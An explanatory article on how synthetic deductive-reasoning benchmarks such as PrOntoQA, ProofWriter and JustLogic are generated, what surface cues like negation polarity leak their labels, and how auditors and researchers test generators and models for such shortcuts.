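# Shortcut solutions in synthetic deductive-reasoning benchmarks

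## How synthetic deduction tests are made and what a hop is

A synthetic deductive-reasoning benchmark is a set of logic questions written by a computer program. Each question gives a short invented theory, for example that every wumpus is a tumpus and that Rex is a wumpus, and asks whether a statement follows from it. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how reliably language models draw the conclusions that the given sentences guarantee. When a program generates thousands of questions by the same procedure, their wording can contain a pattern that predicts the answer, and a model that finds the pattern can score well with little or no deduction. Knowing how the questions are made makes it easier to spot such patterns and to judge scores that may depend on them.

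### Why researchers generate the questions

Saparov and He (2022) pointed out in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* that ordinary reasoning questions, such as school maths problems, have two faults as tests of deduction. A model may retrieve the answer from knowledge it learned in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on huge amounts of text). The questions may also contain accidental correlations that let a model guess the answer.

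Invented nouns deal with the first fault. A model cannot recall whether wumpuses are opaque, because the answer depends only on what the question states. *JustLogic* (2025), which introduced a later benchmark of this kind, describes the aim as measuring deduction separately from a model's prior knowledge. The second fault is much harder to remove, and generated questions can have it too.

Generation also makes the answer certain, because the program starts from a proof and so has the correct answer and every step towards it before it writes any text. *DeduCE* (2025), a framework for evaluating deduction, cites this exactness and control over length as reasons to use synthetic data. The program lays out the inferences as a graph, and the number of edges between the first premise and the target is the number of reasoning steps. Researchers can make a question harder by asking for a longer path.

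A benchmark is contaminated when its material has leaked into a model's training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, separates a severe form of contamination from a milder one. In the severe form, the training data contain the test questions or near copies, and the model can repeat memorised answers. A generator prevents this because it can write new questions on the day of the test. In the milder form, the model has been trained on thousands of questions of the same type and can answer the next one by completing a familiar pattern. New questions from an old template do little to prevent that. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *QMFOL* that the early template-based datasets may overlap with training data.

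### The parts of a question

The example below comes from PrOntoQA, the dataset that Saparov and He introduced in October 2022. Its sentences appear here in their original order.

| Sentence | Kind | Role in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Each cat is a carnivore. | rule | first hop |
| Every carnivore is not herbivorous. | rule | second hop |
| Carnivores are mammals. | rule | none |
| All mammals are warm-blooded. | rule | none |
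| Mammals are vertebrates. | rule | none |
| Every vertebrate is an animal. | rule | none |
| Animals are multicellular. | rule | none |
| Fae is a cat. | fact | starting point |
| True or false: Fae is not herbivorous. | query | statement to judge |

A *fact* describes one individual, here Fae, and a *rule* covers every member of a class. The facts and rules together form the *context*, which is all the model may reason from. The *query* is the statement the model must judge, and the *label* is the correct answer, here True.

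The question requires only one kind of inference, *modus ponens*: from f(a) and ∀x(f(x) → g(x)), conclude g(a). If a has the property f, and everything with f also has g, then a has g. For example, "Fae is a cat" and "each cat is a carnivore" together give "Fae is a carnivore". Each application of a rule to an established fact is a *hop*, and Saparov and He use the same word for modus ponens in their appendix. A second hop applies the rule about carnivores to "Fae is a carnivore" and yields "Fae is not herbivorous". These two hops form the *gold proof*, the correct chain of steps from which the generator built the question.

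The gold proof uses three of the eight context sentences. The other five are *distractors*, which are true within the theory but don't help answer this query. They can still mislead a model, because two rules apply to "Fae is a carnivore" and only one leads to the goal. A model that picks the other, "carnivores are mammals", makes a valid inference that doesn't help prove the goal.

In some experiments the model must give only the label, while in others it can first write out its reasoning, called its *chain of thought*. A good chain of thought for the Fae item restates the gold proof and then gives the label True.

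A *surface cue* is a feature of the text, such as word count, that predicts the label without any deduction. A *shortcut* is a way of answering that relies on a surface cue instead of deduction. For example, if a generator produced longer contexts for True questions than for False ones, a model could do better than guessing by counting words, without applying any rules.

### How PrOntoQA builds an item

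PrOntoQA is short for "Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering". An ontology here is a small hierarchy of concepts. The generator works in four steps.

The generator first invents a hierarchy of concepts. Saparov and He kept the hierarchy linear to limit the complexity of the questions, so it forms a single chain of three to ten concepts. In the Fae item, the chain runs from cat through carnivore, mammal and vertebrate to animal. A concept may also have a property, which the generator either affirms or denies. In this item, carnivores are not herbivorous, mammals are warm-blooded and animals are multicellular, while cats and vertebrates have no property of their own.

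To build the proof, the generator picks a starting concept at random and states that an individual belongs to it ("Fae is a cat"). It then moves up the chain, one hop at a time, until the proof reaches the length the researcher chose. The last hop can lead to a concept ("Fae is a carnivore") or a property ("Fae is not herbivorous").

In the third step, a small grammar turns the hierarchy into English. It may write the same link as "all cats are carnivores" or "every cat is a carnivore". The generator translates the whole chain, including the links the proof didn't use, and these become the five distractors in the Fae item. It also adds one sentence about a concept outside the chain to prevent an easy guess, though the Fae item as printed lacks this sentence.

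Last, the generator writes the query. Half the time, at random, it uses the conclusion of the proof, "Fae is not herbivorous", and the label is True. Otherwise it uses the opposite, "Fae is herbivorous", and the label is False. A False item therefore has as complete a proof as a True one. In both cases, the model has to derive that Fae is not herbivorous and then compare this with the query.

The word "not" adds little logic to PrOntoQA's proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) classifies them as needing only modus ponens, because the negated properties behave like ordinary properties with special names. If an invented adjective replaced "not herbivorous" throughout the context, the proof would still have two hops. Only the final comparison with the query depends on the negation. However, "not" is a conspicuous word, and its position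 can reveal the answer.

### The settings

Saparov and He varied the number of hops (1, 3 or 5) and the order of the sentences, which either followed the order of the proof (bottom-up) or reversed it (top-down). The Fae item is bottom-up, so a reader can apply the rules in the order they appear.

The third setting was the type of ontology. A *fictional* ontology uses invented nouns. A *true* ontology uses real nouns and agrees with the real world; the generator picks one of three that the researchers wrote by hand. A *false* ontology also uses real nouns but arranges them at random, so it probably contains a rule like "all mammals are cats". The false setting separates models that follow the given rules from models that rely on real-world facts.

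Saparov and He ran 400 questions for each combination, each preceded by eight worked examples. The strongest model they tested was text-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model from the InstructGPT series. It handled 1 and 3 hops quite well, but its accuracy fell to chance on 5-hop questions with invented nouns and top-down order. It did much better with true ontologies, where its accuracy did not drop from 3 hops to 5. Saparov and He attribute this to the model using background knowledge to skip hops. This is a very strong argument for using invented nouns. It also counts against the Fae item as a test, because a model that knows anything about cats can answer it without reading the context.

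Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) report in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* that the released PrOntoQA data stop at 4 to 5 hops and that the published generator cannot go further, because it takes a random walk through a random ontology with only 17 concept names. They replaced that part of the generator with a chain of exactly *k* + 1 concepts for a *k*-hop proof, enlarged the vocabulary to 624 names and 274 adjectives, and produced items of up to 64 hops. A separate solver checked each item's label and proof length.

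PrOntoQA has become easy at its original lengths. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, ran five recent models on 200 PrOntoQA questions and found a mean accuracy of 99.5% with a chain of thought. When the models gave only the label, the mean was 95.2%, and a single model at 76% accounts for the whole shortfall. They call the dataset saturated and keep it as a sanity check. Researchers still use it to study *latent reasoning*, which happens inside the network and never appears as text. They often use small models and may train them on thousands of items from the same generator that later produces the test.

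### Other datasets, and the statement that nobody can prove

In PrOntoQA, the context always proves or disproves the statement in question. Other generators also include statements that the context neither proves nor disproves, and the correct answer for these statements varies by generator.

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker, a test in which a model must use a set of facts and rules about people or animals to decide whether a statement is true. RuleTaker uses a *closed-world assumption*, which means that anything the context does not prove counts as false, so there is no separate "not provable" answer.

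*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) extends RuleTaker by supplying proofs along with the answers and making two versions of the questions. One keeps RuleTaker's closed-world assumption. The other is *open-world* and allows a third answer, Unknown, for statements that the context neither proves nor refutes.

The task in SimpleLogic, from *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), is to decide whether a query is provable. Every statement is about which adjectives apply to one person, Alice, and the rules have one to three conditions and no negation. The label False means only that the query is not provable.

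ProsQA asks which of two concepts applies to an individual, as in "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built each item so that the rules lead from the individual to only one of the two. The wrong option is therefore the unprovable one, and there is no separate "not provable" answer. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, treat the task as finding which of two points in a graph is reachable from a given start, and put the accuracy of random guessing at 50%.

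These conventions affect what a correct False shows about a model's reasoning. In SimpleLogic, False is correct when every route to the query fails, but a model that stops searching early and answers False gets the same credit as one that checks every route. In PrOntoQA, the same label requires a proof of the query's negation. Canoğlu and Qara list PrOntoQA as closed-world, but the closed-world assumption has no effect there because the context proves or disproves every query.

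### What a hop count is meant to measure

Researchers report accuracy by hop count because they take the count to measure how much deduction a problem requires. They do so because each conclusion in the gold proof serves as a premise for the next, and no rule in the context links the start directly to the end. If accuracy falls between 1 hop and 5, the natural reading is that the model has trouble chaining inferences. If accuracy stays level, the natural reading is that the model chains them well.

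The hop count leaves out search, the work of choosing among rules that all apply. Huang and colleagues measure search separately as *lookahead*, the number of steps outward from the starting point that must be explored before the correct next step becomes clear. If only one rule applies at the start, the lookahead is 1 however far away the goal is. PrOntoQA's chains are long but nearly free of branches, since the only branches are properties, which lead nowhere. A model can still go wrong at a fork. In a 5-hop item printed by Saparov and He, the correct proof ends at "Alex is not hot". The InstructGPT model made the first four hops correctly, skipped the rule it needed, reached the top of the chain and then made up a rule to continue. ProsQA has more branching by design, and its average item has 36 links among 23 points and a shortest proof of about four steps.

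Unprovable statements have no proof in which to count hops, so RuleTaker assigns them a depth based on how far an attempted proof gets before it fails. This groups a proof of depth 3 with a failure at depth 3, and the proportions of each can vary with depth. In ProofWriter's open-world data, Huang and colleagues found that Unknown is the right answer to 69% of the questions at depth 0 and 3% at depth 5.

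Every such comparison assumes that a longer proof forces more deduction. The generator guarantees that a five-hop proof exists and, in PrOntoQA, that it is the only proof, but it cannot guarantee that a model needs the proof to reach the label. The 2022 model already skipped some hops in the true ontologies by using facts about animals. A surface cue would let a model skip hops in the ontologies about wumpuses too, and reading the answer off the wording need not take more work at 5 hops than at 1.

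## Finding the surface rules that give away the answer

Anyone with a benchmark's generator can look for surface cues before running a model. Testing a suspected cue takes only a few lines of code to predict labels from it on a large batch of generated items and count how often the predictions are right. PrOntoQA is a good place to start because its creators published a cue they found in their own generator.

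### The lookup rule

Saparov and He describe the cue in an appendix on avoiding shortcuts. The property in the query appears in exactly one sentence of the context, unless the generator adds an extra sentence to prevent this. In their example, the question is whether Sally, a cat, is a vertebrate. A model only has to find the sentence "Every ___ is a vertebrate" or "Every ___ is not a vertebrate" and check whether it contains "not". Saparov and He added the extra sentence after finding that InstructGPT got nearly every label right without it.

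In the Fae item, which was printed without the extra sentence, "herbivorous" appears once in the context, in "Every carnivore is not herbivorous". The query, "Fae is not herbivorous", also negates the property, so the lookup rule answers True. If the query is "Fae is herbivorous", only the context sentence negates it, so the rule answers False. Both answers are correct, but the rule would give the same answers if "Fae is a cat" were deleted, even though nothing about Fae would then follow from the context.

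The surface rule works because PrOntoQA's context always proves or disproves the query. If only one sentence mentions the queried property, that sentence must be the last rule in the gold proof, and its *polarity* (whether it affirms the property or denies it with "not") is the polarity of the conclusion. The earlier hops only establish that the last rule applies to Fae, so a model can skip them if it relies on the question having an answer.

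The lookup rule needs no more inference steps for a long proof than for a short one. In the 5-hop item about Alex, the gold proof runs from zumpus through tumpus, wumpus and impus to dumpus, and then applies "Every dumpus is not hot". Without the extra sentence, the lookup rule needs only that last sentence and the query, "Alex is hot", to answer False. A longer context gives the model more text to scan, but the model never has to apply a rule to a conclusion it has just drawn.

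The extra sentence in the Alex item, "Every yumpus is hot", is an *opposing distractor*, which attaches the queried property, with its polarity reversed, to an irrelevant concept. Two sentences now mention "hot", one positively and one negatively, so finding the word is no longer enough to determine the answer.

### Counting the word "not"

The lookup rule can also be written as arithmetic. Let *g* be 1 if the matching context sentence contains "not" and 0 if it doesn't, and define *q* the same way for the query.

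| Matching sentence | Query | *g* + *q* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnivores are herbivorous. | Fae is herbivorous. | 0 | True |
| Carnivores are herbivorous. | Fae is not herbivorous. | 1 | False |
| Carnivores are not herbivorous. | Fae is herbivorous. | 1 | False |
| Carnivores are not herbivorous. | Fae is not herbivorous. | 2 | True |

The answer is True exactly when *g* + *q* is even. The last row shows the Fae item, and the row above shows the same item with its query flipped.

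This form suggests an even cruder rule, which is to count every "not" in the prompt and answer True if the total is even. A model using this rule wouldn't need to find the matching sentence. The rule works on the Fae item because "not" doesn't appear in the only other property sentences, which say that mammals are warm-blooded and animals are multicellular. The total is 2 for the original query and 1 for the flipped one.

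In general, the crude rule's accuracy depends on those other property sentences. Suppose there are *m* of them and the generator negates each independently with probability *p*. Let *K* be the number it negates. The total count is *g* + *q* + *K*, so its parity is right exactly when *K* is even.

To find that probability, consider the quantity (−1)^*K*, which is 1 when *K* is even and −1 when *K* is odd. Its average is P(even) − P(odd). Each sentence contributes a factor that averages (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*, and the sentences are independent, so the average is also (1 − 2*p*)^*m*. Since P(even) and P(odd) add up to 1,

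P(the count gives the right answer) = (1 + (1 − 2*p*)^*m*) / 2.

| Other property sentences (*m*) | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 75.6% | 60.8% | 50% |
| 7 | 60.5% | 51.4% | 50% |

For example, if *p* = 0.2 and there are three other sentences, the probability that none is negated is 0.512 and the probability that exactly two are negated is 0.096, for a total of 0.608. If *p* = 0.5, a single extra property sentence makes the count uninformative.

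The Alex item has seven other property sentences, one of which contains "not" ("Every rompus is not kind"). "Every dumpus is not hot" also contains "not", and the query doesn't, so the total is 2 and the crude rule wrongly answers True. The lookup rule would have got this item right before the generator added the distractor. So even if the whole-prompt count scores near 50%, the generator may still leave the lookup cue in its items, and an auditor should score the two rules separately.

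If *p* is above 0.5 and *m* is odd, the crude rule is right less than half the time, and a model could beat chance by reversing it. At *p* = 0.8 and *m* = 3, the rule scores 39.2% and its reverse scores 60.8%. An audit should therefore treat a score well below chance as a leak too. The formula also assumes that the generator negates each sentence independently. If a builder instead negates exactly two of every four other sentences to keep the items uniform, *K* is always 2 and the crude rule is right on every item.

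Counting "not" can fail when a sentence expresses negation another way. "No carnivore is herbivorous" denies the property without using "not". If half of the matching sentences are negative and the generator writes half of those with "no", then *g* is wrong on a quarter of the items, and the accuracy of counting "not" in the matching sentence and the query falls from 100% to 75%. Antonyms cause a similar problem. If the context states that dumpuses are cold and the query is "Alex is hot", there is no matching word and no "not" to count, although the answer is False if "cold" means "not hot".

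This is weak protection, though, because language models can process both negation words like "no" and opposites like "hot" and "cold", so they can still use the polarity cue. A careful auditor therefore takes the polarity from the generator's symbols, where "not herbivorous" and "no carnivore is herbivorous" look the same, and also scores the rule on the printed text.

No published report appears to describe a model that counts negations on PrOntoQA. The published account describes the shortcut as lookup, and counting is only derived from how the generator works. *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models*, by Saparov, Pang and colleagues, extends PrOntoQA to more kinds of inference and describes a different kind of shortcut. It points out that if "All cats are feline" is the only sentence that begins "All cats are", a model can follow it without choosing.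 The paper therefore adds a second rule for each hop, such as "All cats are graceful", so that the model has to choose. A model that follows the only available rule still makes every hop but avoids search, so counting "not" wouldn't detect this shortcut.

### When the query alone is enough

Each PrOntoQA query is either the conclusion or its negation, with equal probability. Even so, the query alone provides information about the answer unless half of the conclusions are negative.

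Suppose that 20 of every 100 proofs end in a negative conclusion, and that 50 queries repeat the conclusion (True) while 50 state its opposite (False). Of the True queries, 10 contain "not". Of the False queries, 40 do, because negating an affirmative conclusion adds a "not". Answering False whenever the query contains "not", and True otherwise, is therefore right 80% of the time, without reading the context. In general, if a share *c* of the conclusions are negative, this rule scores 1 − *c* and its reverse scores *c*.

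Proofs that end at a concept are an extreme case, because a PrOntoQA rule that links two concepts, such as "every cat is a carnivore", is always affirmative. Among these items, *c* is therefore 0 and the query alone always gives the label. An auditor should score the query-only rule separately on items that end at a concept and items that end at a property, since an average over both can hide a perfect cue in one group.

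ProofWriter has a large cue of this type. In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) looked at test questions in which the context either proves or refutes the query. The query was negative in 96% of the refuted cases and 7% of the proved ones. Answering "refuted" exactly when the query is negative is therefore right on 96% of the refuted cases and 93% of the proved ones, an average of 94.5%. They found 22 questions on which this rule fails, which is consistent with a sample of 200 refuted queries (8 failures) and 200 proved ones (14 failures).

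The calculation above predicts roughly these figures for a generator whose provable statements are nearly all affirmative, with *c* between 4% and 7%. This can happen without a mistake in the code. The theories mostly state what things are, so a false statement about them usually contains "not".

### Writing down candidate rules

The cues so far came from asking how the generator makes True items differ from False ones, and the same question works for any generator. An auditor can go through the program and note every choice that depends on the label: where the query comes from, which template it uses, and which sentences the program adds or removes. The auditor can then score a rule based on each choice.

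The audit of *JustLogic* is an example. The dataset has three answers, True, False and Uncertain, so random guessing scores 33.3%. For a True or False item, the generator uses the argument's conclusion or its negation as the query. For an Uncertain item, it takes an unrelated sentence on the same topic from a large collection of real-world statements. This difference suggests the rule of answering Uncertain when the statement in the query doesn't occur in the context, and otherwise using the wording of the negations to choose between True and False.

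The rule scores 71.8% on the 1,050 test items when it works from the printed text, higher than six of the ten language models in the same evaluation. When it uses the generator's own symbols, which show unambiguously whether two sentences express the same statement, it scores 79.6%, higher than seven of the models. The rule works despite JustLogic's 15 ways of wording a negation, including "The claim that x does not reflect reality".

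The longest run of words shared by the query and the context averages 10.4 words for True items, 10.3 for False and 2.5 for Uncertain. The overlap rule separates Uncertain items from the rest with 89.2% accuracy on the printed text and 98.1% with the symbols.

The audit also found a second cue, unrelated to overlap. The generator always puts a True or False query through a template, such as "It is a fact that...", but usually prints an Uncertain query unchanged. Only 37.9% of Uncertain queries have recognisable template wording, compared with 94.2% of True and 99.1% of False queries. A rule based on the template alone, without the context, scores 66.4%. Drawing the Uncertain queries from the context would remove the first cue but not this one, so the whole audit is worth rerunning after every repair.

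Another rule worth trying on any task with a story is to answer from the last relevant sentence. Juran and colleagues applied it to a dataset that describes objects in seven boxes, lists a series of moves and asks what one box contains. In the basic version, the last sentence that names an object always gives its final location, however many moves the story has. In a harder version, the moves don't name the objects, and the rule's accuracy falls from 82% with one move to 54% with five or more.

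| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, no opposing distractor | True if the matching sentence and the query have the same polarity | 100% by construction | two sentences |
| ProofWriter, provable or refutable queries | refuted if the query is negative | 94.5% | query |
| JustLogic | Uncertain if there is no overlap, otherwise go by the negations | 71.8% | context and query |
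| JustLogic | go by the template of the query | 66.4% | query |
| Boxes, basic version | go by the last sentence naming the object | 100% | one sentence per object |

Scoring each rule at every hop count also helps, because an average can hide a cue that gets stronger with depth. Juran and colleagues found such a cue in their own training data when they compared two sets of generated problems. The proofs had the same nominal length in both sets, but nearly every step was necessary in one set, while at most three were in the other. Negation separated refuted from proved queries by 0.34 in the first set and by 0.13 in the second, because the deeper proofs more often ended in a refuted negative statement. The deeper set at first seemed to train better models, but most of that advantage came from the cue.

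### Fitting a word-count classifier

Hand-written rules only cover the cues that somebody thought of, but a simple classifier can find some of the others. This is usually a *bag-of-words* model, which counts how often each word occurs, ignores word order, and learns a weight for each word from labelled items. The auditor trains it on one batch of generated items and tests it on another. Since the model can't chain rules together, any score clearly above chance is evidence of a surface cue.

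A score near chance is weak evidence that a dataset has no shortcuts. On JustLogic, a bag-of-words classifier given both the context and the query scored 37.0%, barely above the 35.0% from always answering Uncertain. Yet a two-part rule scores 71.8% on the same dataset.

There are two likely reasons for the miss. One is that overlap is a relation between the query and the context, but a bag of words mixes the two, so it doesn't record whether a word from the query also appeared in the context. The other is that a long context outweighs a short query. When *JustLogic* used a bag-of-words variant that gives rare words more weight, the classifier scored 38.4% on the context and query together and 63.2% on the query alone. So the auditor should fit one classifier to the query, one to the context and one to both, and add a few features that compare the two, such as the number of shared words and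 whether their polarity matches.

This kind of classifier also misses the parity cue. A linear model adds up its word weights and compares the total with a threshold. In the table for *g* and *q*, a total of 0 means True, 1 means False and 2 means True, so no single threshold can separate 1 from both 0 and 2. A classifier that can learn combinations of features could find the cue, but the simplest fix is to add "the count is even" as a feature.

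### Testing one feature at a time

With hundreds of features, some will correlate with the labels by chance. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) provides a test for distinguishing these from real cues. The test is based on the assumption that in a task that requires understanding, no single feature should carry information about the label. If there are two equally common labels, the items containing any given word should divide evenly between them.

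Let *n* be the number of items that contain the feature, *p̂* the share of those items with a given label, and *p*₀ the share expected by chance. The test statistic is

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

It measures how far the observed share lies above the expected one, in units of the variation that chance alone would produce. With two balanced labels *p*₀ is 1/2, and solving for *p̂* gives the share at which a feature becomes suspicious:

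*p̂* = *z*\*/(2√*n*) + 1/2,

where *z*\* is the cutoff for the chosen significance level.

The cutoff has to allow for the number of features tested, because at a significance level of 0.01, about one harmless feature in a hundred fails the test. Gardner and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of features tested. For a generator with 500 features, the level becomes 0.01/500 = 0.00002, and the one-sided cutoff rises from 2.33 to about 4.11.

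ProofWriter's cue passes this cutoff easily. Among 200 refuted and 200 proved queries, 192 of the refuted ones and 14 of the proved ones are negative. The feature "the query is negative" occurs in *n* = 206 items, with *p̂* = 192/206 = 0.932 for the label "refuted". The standard error is 0.5/√206 = 0.0348, so *z* = 0.432/0.0348 = 12.4. At this sample size, any share above 64.3% would have been suspicious.

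Detecting a weak cue takes more data. Suppose that 230 of the 400 items containing some word are True, a share of 57.5%. Then *z* = 0.075/0.025 = 3.0, which would be significant if this were the only word tested but isn't after the correction. If the share stays at 57.5%, the word will cross the corrected cutoff once about 750 items contain it. Writing the extra items by hand would be slow, but a generator can produce them in seconds.

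The test accounts for word frequency, unlike a plain ranking of words by how strongly they predict a label. Gardner and colleagues ran it on SNLI, a dataset of human-written sentence pairs labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. With about 28,000 words and *p*₀ = 1/3, they found far more suspicious words than a ranking would suggest, because many common words predict a label only weakly. Their analysis counted every appearance of a word. For a generator it is safer to count a word at most once per item, because ten copies of "every" in one context share one label and so aren't ten independent observations.

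Their paper also has a calculation that applies directly to generators that discard items. They model bias as rejection. A person draws an item from a balanced distribution and, if it has the feature and the "wrong" label, discards it with probability *r* and draws again. The share with the favoured label among items that have the feature is then 1/(2 − *r*). They had human writers in mind, but programs also reject items, for example when a theory contains a contradiction or a proof is too short. If such a filter removes 20% of the False items that contain a certain word, the True share among items with that word rises from 50% to 55.6%. Generating more data does not reduce this bias but makes it easier to detect, which takes about 1,370 items with the corrected cutoff above.

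The test is sound, but it checks only the features the auditor lists, one at a time, so it can miss cues that depend on a combination of features. Suppose that half of PrOntoQA's conclusions are negative, which removes the query-only cue. Half the labels are then True among items where the matching sentence contains "not", and also among items where the query does. Both features pass with *z* near 0, yet together they determine the answer. If the auditor adds "*g* + *q* is even" to the list, about 500 of 1,000 items have the feature, all of them are True, and *z* is 22.4.

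Gardner and colleagues admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues argue that no list of such features can be complete, because even features as plain as the number of rules can leak the label, and any two features can combine into a new one. An audit can therefore prove that a generator has a cue, but not that it has none.

### Checking that the proof is needed

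All of these checks examine the text. Another check, which also needs no model, is whether an item's logic forces a solver to go through the gold proof, since many datasets allow other proofs.

Juran and colleagues call a step *mandatory* if it occurs in every proof of the query. To test a step, a program removes that application of a rule, derives everything that still follows from the context, and checks whether the query is included. Both hops of the Fae item are mandatory if modus ponens is the only rule allowed. Without the step to "Fae is a carnivore", "Fae is not herbivorous" can't be derived.

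Whether a step is mandatory depends on which rules of inference the solver may use. A solver that can combine two of the problem's rules could first conclude that no cat is herbivorous and then apply that to Fae. This proof also has two steps and needs the same three sentences, but it shares no step with the gold proof, so neither step of the gold proof is mandatory. Allowing more rules of inference can only make more steps avoidable. For PrOntoQA, it is therefore more informative to ask which sentences every proof needs, since that answer doesn't change when the solver can combine rules.

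The results differ a lot between datasets. In FLD×2, a generated corpus that uses many kinds of inference, problems labelled as depth 5 have about two mandatory steps on average. In 8% of ProverQA's easy problems and 54% of its hard ones, the conclusion follows from fewer premises than the official reasoning cites. A model that finds the shorter route is still reasoning correctly, but the depth label overstates how much reasoning the problem requires.

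ProofWriter does very well on this check. Its depth-5 questions have 4.74 mandatory steps on average, out of 5.05 in the smallest proof. Yet in the same dataset, the polarity of the query gives the answer 94.5% of the time. The check on the logic measures how much reasoning a solver must do if it works from the context, but a model that relies on the word "not" skips that reasoning. A builder needs to run both kinds of audit, because a dataset can pass either one and fail the other.

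## Checking whether a model uses the shortcut

An audit of a generator shows which surface rules would predict the labels, but a model that scores well may not be using them. For PrOntoQA, the published evidence that a model did use one is Saparov and He's remark that InstructGPT predicted the labels "almost perfectly" when the extra sentence was left out.

Saparov and He give no table or accuracy figure to support the remark. They don't say how many hops the questions had or whether the model wrote a chain of thought first, and they describe no experiment that tests the lookup explanation against deduction.

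The missing hop count matters most, because near-perfect label accuracy is only surprising on questions that are otherwise hard for the model. InstructGPT did quite well on 1-hop and 3-hop questions even with the extra sentence, so it could have deduced those labels. On 5-hop questions with invented nouns and top-down order, it gave a valid proof only 54.5% of the time. If its label accuracy on those questions rose to nearly 100% without the extra sentence, deduction would be a poor explanation, because removing the sentence doesn't shorten the proof, although it may make the search a little easier.

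A better experiment would run the same 400 questions in both versions and report the results separately for each hop count. That would show whether the sentence affects the results. Other tests are needed to find out what the model does with the rest of the context.

### Changing one item in several ways

The tests below alter a question so that a model that deduces its answer and a model that uses a surface rule should respond differently. Here is a shortened Fae item with invented words:

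> Each wumpus is a tumpus. Every tumpus is not opaque. Tumpuses are impuses. All impuses are shy. Fae is a wumpus. True or false: Fae is not opaque.

The correct label is True, and both the lookup rule and counting every "not" also give True.

The simplest test is to hide the context and show the model only the query. A model that reasons and a model that uses the lookup rule both need the context, so either should score about 50% over many items. A score well above that suggests the model is using a cue in the query, such as the polarity cue in ProofWriter, or outside knowledge. A score near 50% doesn't rule out the lookup rule, because the model may still use it when it sees the context.

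Deleting a middle link of the proof is a more revealing test. Without "Each wumpus is a tumpus", nothing connects Fae to opacity. A model that reasons should answer "Unknown", while a model using lookup still answers True. The test only works if "Unknown" is an allowed answer. If the only options are True and False, a model that reasons well may assume that the question has an answer, guess the missing link and also answer True. Some models were trained on only two labels and may never output a third. For those, the tester can check whether the probability of True falls towards one half after the deletion.

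Reversing the polarity of the matching sentence doesn't separate deduction from lookup. If the sentence becomes "Every tumpus is opaque", the correct answer and the lookup rule's answer both change to False, so the test only catches a model that ignores the context. An irrelevant sentence is worth reversing too. With "All impuses are not shy", deduction and lookup still give True, but a model that counts every "not" would switch to False.

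A *contrast pair* consists of two nearly identical questions with opposite correct answers. The difference between them has to change the proof but not the cue. One way is to add the opposing distractor "Every yumpus is opaque" to both questions and then, in the second, replace "Each wumpus is a tumpus" with "Each wumpus is a yumpus". The correct answer to the first is still True, and the correct answer to the second is False. Both have two hops, the same query and the same number of "not"s. A model that counts "not"s, reads only the query, or looks up whichever sentence about opacity comes first gives both questions the same answer, so it gets exactly one right.

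Counting the pairs in which a model gets both answers right helps distinguish a fixed surface rule from independent errors. Suppose a model deduces both answers in a share *s* of the pairs and applies the rule to the rest, getting one answer right in each. Its accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 on single questions but only *s* on pairs. A model that never deduces therefore scores 50% on questions and 0% on pairs, whereas random guessing gives 50% and 25%. The difference shrinks at higher accuracies. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly would get both answers right in 60% of pairs if it used the fixed rule whenever it didn't deduce, and in 64% if its errors were independent, so telling the two apart takes many pairs.

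The last test changes the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each position in the text. If the model works through the proof, some of those numbers should represent the conclusion that Fae is a tumpus. Overwriting them with noise should break the deduction but not affect an answer found by lookup. Another version of the test replaces them with the hidden state from a question where Fae is a yumpus and yumpuses are opaque. A model that works through the proof should then switch its answer to False, which is a more specific prediction than a drop in accuracy. Both versions require access to the model's internals and some idea of where the conclusion is stored.

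| Change to the item | Reasoner | Lookup rule | Counting every "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | True | True | True |
| context hidden | can't tell | can't tell | False |
| middle link deleted | can't tell | True | True |
| matching sentence reversed | False | False | False |
| irrelevant sentence reversed | True | True | False |
| contrast pair with opposing distractor | True, then False | same answer twice | True twice |
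| "Fae is a tumpus" overwritten with noise | can't tell | True | True |

### A pull towards "false" that the data did not teach

Polarity can affect a model's answers even on data where polarity doesn't predict the correct answer. In *Logical Negation Augmenting and Debiasing for Prompt-based Methods*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from 2018 and 2019, on RuleTaker, ProofWriter and LogicNLI without training them on these tasks. LogicNLI is a dataset of short theories that covers seven logical operations. The researchers placed the context and the statement in a template with a blank and took the answer from the model's prediction for the blank.

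On RuleTaker's depth-0 questions, RoBERTa classified 64.6% of the statements containing "not" as false, although only 48.8% were false. It classified 61.3% of the statements without "not" as true. On LogicNLI, BERT's median accuracy across eight templates was about 45% for negation and about 65% for each of the other operations.

Because the RuleTaker labels were nearly balanced, scoring a query-only rule on these questions would have shown almost no sign of a shortcut. The models already had the habit of answering by the query's polarity, and it lowered their accuracy here. A clean audit therefore shows that a polarity rule won't improve accuracy on a benchmark, but a model may still apply one.

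Li and colleagues also proposed a correction called NAND, for "negation augmenting and negation debiasing". The model judges both the statement and its negation, and the method adds up the results:

score for True = P(True | statement) + P(False | negated statement).

The score for False works the same way with the labels swapped. If the dataset has a third label for unprovable statements, NAND adds a small constant to that label's score. On ProofWriter's depth-5 set, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 55.7% to 70.7% without the constant and to 72.9% with it. On RuleTaker, where a statement labeled False may only be unprovable, Li and colleagues used a reduced version of NAND. RoBERTa's accuracy at depth 5 rose from 69.8% to 72.2%.

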